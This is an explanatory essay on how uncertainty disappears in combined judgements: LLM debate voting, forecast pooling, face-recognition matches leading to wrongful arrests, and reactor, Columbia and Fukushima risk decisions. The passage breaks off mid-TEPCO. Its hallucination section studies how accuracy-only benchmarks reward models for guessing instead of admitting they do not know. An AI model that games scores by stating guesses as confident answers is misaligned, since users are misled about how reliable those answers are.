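One experiment used three small models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had a different role, such as a "Rigorous Auditor" with instructions to resist conformity. The models answered 1,754 questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense, first separately and then in two rounds of debate in which they received one another's answers. The system then took a majority vote.

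The final vote split two to one on 686 questions (39.1% of the total). The minority was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%), so the majority was usually right even when the models disagreed. The majority's accuracy over all the questions was 74.3%, and always siding with the minority would have lowered it by 19 percentage points.

He and colleagues attribute the lost answers to errors that the models share because they learned from similar text. The 25.5% does not establish this, because on yes-or-no questions, three independent voters who were each right 74.5% of the time would produce the same figure. Better evidence is that on 15.7% of questions, even a perfect choice between the majority and minority answers would have been wrong. Three independent voters at 70% accuracy would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time. Similar training is one possible explanation, but hard or badly marked questions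 could have the same effect, and so could the debate itself, in which models can lead one another to a wrong answer.

When GPT-4o read the full debates and judged whether the majority or the dissenter was right, it correctly overturned 70 majorities and wrongly overturned 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. It had some ability to spot a good dissent, since 43% of the dissenters it backed were right, compared with 25.5% of all dissenters. But each wrong reversal cancels a correct one, so more than half of its reversals had to be correct to raise accuracy.

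The proposed classifier, Minority Sentinel, is a set of decision trees that uses 22 features of each debate. These include how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority held its position throughout, and whether any model switched sides without giving a reason. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by rating the arguments. The classifier overturns a majority only when it estimates that the probability of the minority being right is above a threshold.

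| Rule for splits | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

Minority Sentinel raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76% but left 136 correct minority answers outvoted. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, perhaps because a dissenting answer can identify a specific arithmetic error. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, it overturned the majority in one of 150 split votes.

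In six of the nine wrong reversals, the dissenter was GPT-4o-mini, the model instructed to resist conformity. Persistence seems to be a useful sign that a dissenter is right, but it is less useful when the dissenter has been told to persist.

Even the gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same results on which they then reported the gain. They acknowledge a risk of overfitting. The best single threshold for all the questions gave a gain of 1.08 points. GPT-4o had no threshold to tune. A judge that intervened only when its confidence was very high might have done better, so the experiment doesn't establish that language models are unsuited to the job.

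The classifier also has to learn from past splits whose correct answers are known, and many institutions have few of those. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested a method that doesn't need known answers. They had one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 12,032 questions 128 times, then divided each question's answers into 16 groups of eight and treated each group as a voter. A group whose eight answers mostly agree keeps most of its voting weight, while a group with mixed answers passes more of its weight to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. A minority of groups with consistent answers can therefore gain weight from majority groups whose answers are mixed.

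On one philosophy question, the groups voted 10 to 6 for a wrong answer, but the transfers of weight reversed the result. Overall accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the 8,099 questions without a lopsided vote, the new method was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times. But Sakai and colleagues marked every tied majority vote as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties.

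### Two ways to average a forecast

Many systems forecast a quantity by giving a probability for each possible value, so there are no votes to count. Suppose a hospital has 25 intensive-care beds, and two epidemic models forecast how many patients will need one next week. Model 1 predicts 10 patients and Model 2 predicts 30. Both forecasts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 2.

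*Quantile averaging* averages the forecasts' values at each percentile. Model 1's 90th percentile is about 12.6 patients and Model 2's is about 32.6, so the combined 90th percentile is 22.6. Repeating this for every percentile gives a normal curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 2.

A *linear pool* averages the models' probabilities for each outcome. Model 1 gives almost no chance of more than 25 patients, Model 2 gives 99.4%, and the pool gives 49.7%. The combined curve keeps both peaks, one at 10 and one at 30. Its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, or 4 + 100 = 104, so its standard deviation is about 10.2.

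| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.2 |
| Chance of 16 to 24 patients | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 25 patients | about 0% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 49.7% |

Quantile averaging assigns a 95% probability to a range that has almost no probability under either model. It also gives the hospital a very low probability of a bed shortage, although a shortage is nearly certain under one of the two models.

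Epidemic forecasters face this choice regularly. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice should depend on why the models differ. If each model describes a different way the epidemic could really go, the disagreement is informative, and the linear pool keeps it. If each model is a noisy attempt to describe the same distribution, the differences are closer to measurement error, and quantile averaging cancels them out. In the hospital example, noise seems unlikely to explain why two confident forecasts are 20 patients apart.

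This advice is meant for when nobody can check the combined forecast against results. Planners often ask what would happen under a particular policy or a new variant of a virus, and those conditions may never arise. Someone then has to choose a rule for combining the forecasts by judging what their disagreement means, and that judgement largely determines whether the final forecast shows the disagreement.

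The linear pool can be too cautious. Howerton and colleagues explain that pooling well-calibrated forecasts that differ from one another produces a curve that is too wide. One remedy, called trimming, gives some forecasts no weight so that outliers don't widen the result. Trimming can improve a forecast, but it may also remove the only model that correctly predicted a shortage.

The pool's extra width helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident, as experts' forecasts may often be. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2023) compared methods of combining experts' judgements across 49 studies. A standard statistical test rejected quantile averaging as inaccurate in 28 studies, an equally weighted average of the experts' probabilities in 2, and a combination that weighted experts by their past performance in 3. The test wrongly rejects a perfectly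 calibrated method 5% of the time, so chance alone would produce about two or three rejections in 49 studies. Quantile averaging also gave the most precise-looking forecasts of the three methods, which could make it the most attractive to someone who had not checked its record.

Statisticians have since developed methods that behave more like one rule at the extremes of a forecast and more like the other in the middle, because each can do better in a different part of the range. The evidence so far favours the linear pool for overconfident experts, but no single rule for every set of models.

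Even with the linear pool, readers can see a minority forecast only if they are shown the whole curve. A mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.2 could equally describe a single broad hump centred on 20 patients. Cal-Adapt's *Model Uncertainty*, a guide for users of Californian climate data, warns that an average of many models can fall between two clusters that predict quite different outcomes, and so hide both.

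## How a doubtful score is presented as a definite answer

Voting or averaging across several models can remove a dissenting prediction before anyone sees it. The uncertainty in a single model's score can also be lost when software or staff turn the score into a name, an instruction or a plain sentence. The recipient may then be unable to tell a strong match from a weak one.

### One search, a million comparisons

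Face-recognition software converts each photograph into a set of numbers that describe the face, and gives any two photographs a *similarity score*. The operator sets a threshold, and every stored photograph that scores above it becomes a candidate match. The *false-match rate* is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that score above the threshold.

Suppose police search one million photographs using a system with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, and the person they want is not in the database. The search should return no candidates, but on average it will return 10 false ones (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000). If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it correctly returns none is about 1 in 22,000 (0.99999^1,000,000).

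A false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to one comparison, so a search that makes a million comparisons returns 10 false candidates on average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the wanted person is in the database, and the software finds him 90% of the time when he is. The average search then also returns 0.45 correct candidates, so about 4% of all candidates are correct, even though the false-match rate is easily misread as 99.999% certainty about each one.

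The number of false candidates grows with the size of the database:

| Photographs searched | Average number of false candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 (a traveller's own passport photo) | 0.00001 |
| 300 (the passengers on one flight) | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 10 |
| 200 million | 2,000 |

The same software can therefore be very reliable at a departure gate and produce mostly false candidates in a national search. Raising the threshold reduces false candidates but makes the software miss more of the people who are in the database. The operator would need a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million to average one false candidate per hundred searches of a million photographs each.

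### What a ranked list leaves out

Police often receive a ranked list of candidates. In a statement published by the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL, 2019), a technical expert who advises defence attorneys explains that each agency chooses how long its lists are, and that some contain a few hundred people. The New York Police Department's system returned 200 or more candidates. The most likely match comes first, and a confidence score may or may not appear beside each name.

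If the 200 entries are all different people, at least 199 of them are wrong. Officers presumably know this about the list as a whole, but the top candidate can still look like a definite match.

| Rank | Score in search 1 | Score in search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In search 1, the top candidate scores much higher than the others. In search 2, the top three have almost equal scores, and a slightly different photograph might change their order. Without the scores, an officer sees the same list both times. A list of fixed length always has somebody at the top, even when the wanted person isn't in the database.

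Even with the scores, the officer would not know the probability that a candidate is the right person. That probability also depends on the size of the database, the chance that the wanted person is in it, and the quality of the photographs. NACDL's expert adds that many algorithms are less accurate when the two photographs were taken six or more years apart.

An analyst usually reviews the list and passes on a name, which somebody then has to check. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, reports in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that police in several cases went straight from a face match to showing witnesses a set of photographs. The other photographs showed people who looked less like the suspect, and the witnesses picked the person the software had found. The ACLU attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only check was an officer's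 comparison of the two pictures.

A witness's agreement with the software is less independent than it seems, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect and the witness is also judging resemblance. A lookalike can easily lead both to the same wrong person. Bank records or a phone's location would be a better check, because they don't depend on appearance.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI's software, which returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and officers arrested her on 14 July while she was babysitting.

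Lipps was in custody for a little over five months, until about 24 December 2025, though several news reports round this up to six. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the face match may not explain all of it. Once she reached North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she had been in Tennessee during the frauds. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge then agreed to dismiss the charges.

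Dave Zibolski, the police chief at the time, acknowledged errors in March 2026. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, he explained that Fargo detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the banks' surveillance pictures as well as the photograph on the card. He pointed out that a person using a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it.

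The search could therefore only suggest whose face was on the card. Even a correct match would not have shown who had stood at the bank counter, which was what the detectives needed to know. They could not have discovered this problem from any similarity score, because the missing information was which photograph West Fargo had searched. This is uncertainty absorption between two departments, since Fargo received the name without a fact that the detectives needed to judge it.

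Lipps is suing the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. According to FOX 9, her lawsuit claims that a West Fargo investigator looked at the same lead and did not seek a warrant. If that is true, someone closer to the search drew a different conclusion from the lead. The lawsuit also claims that Lipps's features, build and tattoos visibly differed from those of the woman in the surveillance footage.

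Clearview is not a defendant. The complaint, which Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes at length, uses the industry's own warnings against the police. It cites vendors' instructions to corroborate any match with other evidence, and policies in West Fargo and the state of North Dakota that forbid officers to rely on a match alone. These warnings are sensible, but they apply equally to every result, so a detective can't learn from them whether a particular match is weak.

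The city and Heck deny breaking the law, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified, concealed that the match was only a lead, or failed to investigate further. They say the police used face recognition alongside other methods, but admit that the Fargo department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training of its own in using it.

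The chief's admission shows that the detectives misunderstood what West Fargo had searched. Whether Heck also overstated the match to the judge is still disputed, and no court has decided whose account of the warrant is right. Gulf News reports that the department has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added supervision of face-recognition leads.

### Mobile Fortify

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border, developed it. An officer photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government records for a match. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, reports that the app links records from the State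 Department, CBP, the FBI and the states.

At the false-match rate in the earlier example, a search of 200 million images would produce about 2,000 false candidates. The app may well use a far stricter threshold, but even a false-match rate of 1 in 200 million would produce one false candidate per search on average.

According to a government privacy document summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app first sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If that finds no match, the officer can use the app to capture the person's fingerprints and search for those. On this description, the fingerprint check does not follow a false match, which is when it would be most useful.

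A second version of the app simplifies the result further. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, describes this version, which CBP made for local police who work with ICE. It reportedly gives officers little information about the person and instructs them to either release the person or contact ICE. Withholding personal records from local police protects privacy, but an officer who sees only an instruction has no basis for questioning it.

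Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, on how ICE treats an apparent match. According to Thompson, ICE officials told the committee that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is an opposition politician's account, and an actual ICE policy might be worded more carefully.

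In a joint letter, the privacy organisation EPIC (2025) and other civil-liberties groups say they know of no other American law-enforcement agency with a policy of treating a face match as definitive. They say that CBP, which built the app, does not do so either, and that its officers check federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. If both descriptions are accurate, two agencies in the same department use the same software but treat a conflicting document in opposite ways.

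A match also can't determine immigration status by itself. It can at most identify a person's record, which may be wrong or out of date. If someone entered on a visa and later became a citizen, the system could match them to the right photograph and still report the wrong status. A birth certificate or naturalisation paper is evidence of status, so ignoring it removes the best chance of finding the error.

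### One woman, two names

A case in Oregon tested the idea of a definitive match. On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn detained a woman the court calls M-J-M-A-. Earlier that day, they had seen a man get into a white van, looked up its number plate and found that the registered owner was on a list of targets. They followed the van without confirming who was driving.

An officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to the court's opinion as reported in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned a different person. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai observed that only fingerprints could have made the officers certain.

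404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites testimony from a CBP official about what appears to be the same incident and reports that both names were wrong. Even without that testimony, at least one must have been wrong, because the app returned two different names for the same woman, and a rule that treated every match as definitive would have accepted both.

The officer holding the phone could see the doubt in this case. The description on his screen was hedged, two results conflicted, and he was unsure himself. The claim of certainty came from officials describing the system to Congress. An agency can therefore suppress doubt by telling its staff how to treat a result, even if the display shows that the result is uncertain.

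Officers also had practical reasons not to dwell on uncertainty. One testified that they were verbally ordered to aim for eight arrests a day. Officers found places to search with a second app, Elite, which maps people who have had some past contact with the immigration system, and these could include citizens who had immigrated lawfully. According to testimony, the app's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

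ICE moved M-J-M-A- to a detention centre in Washington state and released her within days, after she challenged her detention. In February 2026, Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first had probable cause to believe that the person was likely to escape before the officer could get a warrant. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

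Government lawyers argued in court that ICE's acting director had already resolved the problem with a January memo telling officers to assess and record each person's likelihood of escape. The memo and the injunction both concern arrests without warrants, and neither settles how much weight an officer may give to a face match. Two failed searches of one person also can't establish how often the app is wrong.

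### Why language models guess

A language model's output can leave out uncertainty even when nobody has simplified it. The model calculates probabilities for possible next words and builds an answer from them, but the user normally sees only the words. A sentence may read just as confidently when other completions were nearly as probable as when they were very unlikely.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The conflicting dates are good evidence that the model had no reliable answer, but someone who asked only once would have seen a single, precise date.

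Repeating a question does not always expose a mistake. The same model was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 every time, though there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells out its reasoning, gets this right. Better methods can fix a counting error but can't supply a birthday the model never learned.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to both main stages of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text. Producing a valid answer is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as sorting valid answers from invalid ones, because anyone with a model that writes valid answers can use it as a sorter. They simply count an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that

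error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The sorting error is how often this method misjudges an answer when half the answers are valid and half are not. *V*/*E* is the ratio of valid answers to plausible wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would make it fit the text better.

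The result is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once gives a rough estimate of how many do not appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

False answers are still avoidable. A program that answered only from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent a birthday. The second stage, *post-training*, is supposed to make a model more useful and reduce its false statements, so developers could use it to train the model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages this.

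### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model is 60% likely to be right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, and guessing still scores higher on average if the model is only 1% likely to be right.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 70 of them correctly, and a guess on any of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. The first model abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six more right and scores 76, but gives 24 false answers. An accuracy leaderboard ranks the second model higher, so a developer who wants to top it has a reason to train a model that guesses.

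A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking. If a model has probability *p* of being right and loses *c* points for a mistake, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is zero when *c* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the examiner should therefore set the penalty at

*t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence | Average score for a guess at 95% confidence |
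|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 3, a guess made with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. In the test of 100 questions, with the same penalty, the model that abstains would still score 70 points, while the one that guesses would drop to 4.

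Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer of fair quality that contained a falsehood. Several of the tests also use a language model as the marker, which may mark a convincing but wrong answer as correct.

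Special tests for false statements already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They want the established tests to penalise errors and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Stating the threshold makes the test fairer, because the model otherwise has no information about how heavily mistakes are penalised. It also lets examiners check whether a model abstains more often as the threshold rises, which Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*.

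The mathematics shows that a model trying to maximise its score should guess. How far this explains real models' behaviour is less certain. Developers don't have to train a model to maximise its test scores, and they also use human ratings and other methods that can reduce false statements. The paper does not compare two otherwise identical models trained under different marking rules, which would be the most direct test. Its explanation also suits OpenAI, since it places much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. But any company that advertises its position on these leaderboards does have an incentive to maximise its models' scores.

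OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains an older result consistent with the argument. A chart in the report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. Post-training can evidently damage calibration, but the chart does not isolate the effect of right-or-wrong marking. It also measures the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to four options, not its willingness to say "I don't know".

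These measurements are also old by the standards of the field. The chart describes a model from 2023, and the survey of tests describes marking rules as of September 2025. They can explain why a developer might have trained a model to guess, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model released in 2026 abstains or how well its confidence matches its results.

Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess rather than abstain, because a search can fail to find the answer. The right confidence threshold for answering is also not obvious, because a wrong dose in a prescription does more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz, and a general test can't reflect every use. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating it openly matters more than choosing the perfect one.

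Even a good penalty for wrong answers would leave some doubt hidden. If the penalty sets a threshold of 75% confidence, a model scores best by answering whether it is 76% or 99% confident, and the two answers could look identical to the user. The model could also state its confidence, but Kalai and colleagues warn that this can produce unnatural sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

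## How organisations drop or withhold inconvenient predictions

Software and test rules can hide doubt unintentionally, but someone in an organisation usually knows about an inconvenient prediction, or about the weak evidence behind a convenient one, and has to decide what to tell the people in charge. Official inquiries and court cases have reconstructed how staff made that decision at a nuclear regulator, a space agency, a power company and an immigration agency.

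### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began to study how likely serious accidents were at nuclear power stations and how much harm they would do. It wanted a basis for its advice to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, published the final version that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

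No commercial reactor had suffered a core meltdown, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. The team instead listed chains of failures that could lead to one and combined the probabilities of the failures in each chain. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, the chance of the accident is 1 in a million. The method was new, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the doubts of one official, Stephen Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

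In its press release, the NRC expressed no such doubts. It put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living nearby at one in five billion, and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its executive summary, the NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and recommended wider use of its method. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too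 small. They could not say what the right figure was.

One calculation shows how the uncertainty disappeared. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. It put the chance of one rod failing at about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance of all three failing is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred also makes the other two rods fail, the chance is 1 in a million. The team multiplied these two answers and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average of the two is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher.

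Two models disagreed by a factor of a million, and the team merged their answers into one number without carrying the disagreement through to the final error range. Lewis and colleagues considered the lower answer absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The error in practice may have been much smaller than the disagreement between the models. A later analysis, based partly on a shutdown system that engineers had found not working in a German reactor, put the chance of a failed shutdown at only four to five times the study's figure.

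The choice of experts also narrowed the range. The study's health advisers did not cover the full spread of scholarly opinion, so their stated uncertainty was smaller than the disagreement in their field. For example, they assumed that a dose of radiation adds a fixed number of cancers. Other scientists thought that it might multiply a person's existing cancer risk for the rest of their life, an assumption that would have raised the predicted number about fourfold.

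### A summary for the public

The executive summary was by far the most widely read part of the study among policymakers and the public. Lewis's group found that its writers had aimed it at the public, in a "generally soothing tone", when busy decision-makers needed an account of the findings. The summary compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes, air travel and hurricanes, but counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident. It left out the cancer deaths that would come years later, which the main study had calculated.

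The NRC's staff knew about this problem before publication. Several reviewers of the draft had asked them to label the charts "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities". Reviewers also wanted the charts to mark where the curves for other kinds of accident stopped reflecting recorded experience and became extrapolation. The staff did not make either change.

In another case, the staff's answer to a criticism was wrong. Reviewers worried that an accident could contaminate groundwater. The staff replied that the concentration of radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit, even in a fairly small river. Lewis and his colleagues used the study's own figures to calculate that the concentration would be ten times the limit.

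The group had some sympathy for the staff, who faced a flood of comments, many of them worthless, and had developed what it called a "siege mentality". That explains why good criticisms got lost, but not the charts, because changing one word would have taken almost no effort.

The panel, by contrast, published its own disagreement. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that a meltdown was much less likely than experience alone could establish. The other members were less doubtful, but the report includes his view in footnotes, marked with his initials, on the relevant pages.

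On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study, and to hand out future copies of the study only with the criticism attached. It still supported wider use of such calculations where the data were good enough.

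Some in the industry thought the criticism had gone too far. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which sets Lewis's conclusions beside those of the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study most likely exaggerated the risk, and that if it understated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four. The institute does research for power companies, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Even if that conclusion was right, the summary left out how uncertain the figures were.

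The NRC had also neglected some of the study's less comforting results. According to Lewis's group, the study had identified small coolant leaks, minor disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, but the NRC did not give them enough priority in its research and regulation. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted.

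### Columbia and the Crater program

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon protected its front edge. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

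The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to the engineers' doubts during those 16 days. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris, but debris struck Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. As shuttles kept returning safely after such strikes, managers gradually came to see foam as a maintenance problem.

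The engineers who examined the launch film had no sharp picture of the impact. They had also never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, according to the board's account published by Spaceflight Now. They asked for photographs of Columbia in orbit. Meanwhile, the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage with a program called Crater.

Crater was a formula for how deeply debris would penetrate a tile, given the debris's size, speed and angle. Researchers had fitted it to tests with small projectiles. For Columbia, it predicted that the foam could have gone through the tile, which would have exposed the wing's aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry.

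The team had two technical reasons to discount this prediction. In tests, Crater had usually predicted deeper damage than occurred. It also did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which might have stopped the foam. Both points were true, but the first came from tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The team's own slides gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. A program that overestimates the damage from small pieces may underestimate it for large ones, and nobody had tested whether Crater did.

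To assess the wing's front edge, the team relied on tests with ice, which suggested that ice could break through a carbon panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees. The foam might have struck at up to 21 degrees, but foam is lighter than ice, so the engineers judged that the panel would hold. Some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels. SpaceRef reported that Sally Ride, a former astronaut and member of the investigation board, said at a press conference during the investigation that there had been "very little discussion" of the panels.

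### From the slides to the meeting

The team presented its results on 24 January. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a hurried reader would take as good news. At the bottom of the slide, the team stated that the flight was far outside the range of the tests and gave the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, but drew no conclusion.

In a critique printed by the board, Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, pointed out that this slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a measurable difference in a test to damage that could destroy the shuttle. The most important fact was in the smallest type. The engineers had disclosed it without making it the main point, perhaps because they didn't know how much weight to give it.

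Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support for the flight, then summarised the analysis orally for the Mission Management Team, led by Linda Ham. He said the analysis didn't indicate a burn-through, and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. When Ham asked whether the damage would just mean replacing tiles, he agreed, adding that the engineers did not see a threat to safety "yet". Ham then told the meeting that there was no safety problem and nothing to do differently on this flight, leaving out both the uncertainty and the "yet".

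Photographs might have settled the matter. The board counted three requests for them, all unsuccessful. Ham stopped the request on 22 January after asking who needed the pictures and finding no formal requirement for them. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the evidence that might prove it.

Ham had also remarked that nobody could do much about damage in orbit. If so, a warning would have been of little use. NASA later concluded in a study for the board that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

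After the accident, investigators fired foam at a carbon panel from a shuttle's wing and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across. The board concluded that foam had critically damaged the wing's front edge. In findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, it called NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, "inadequate". Crater's prediction was about tiles, so the accident did not really prove it right, but the prediction would have been useful as a reason to look at the wing.

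The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find NASA's safety staff deeply involved at every level of shuttle management but did not, according to its report's chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). NASA later created a formal procedure for technical dissent.

### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published an assessment warning that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. That stretch included the area off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record.

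The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, it began to review its tsunami defences. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the government assessment to calculate that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground around the reactors was about 10 metres above sea level.

Prosecutors said that three senior executives regularly took part in the safety review, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). The company considered building a seawall, but prosecutors alleged that the executives put it off to save money. Neither side disputes that in July 2008 Sakae Muto, one of the three, decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the calculation method first. The executives argued that the estimate was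 too unreliable to act on and that asking independent experts was a reasonable next step.

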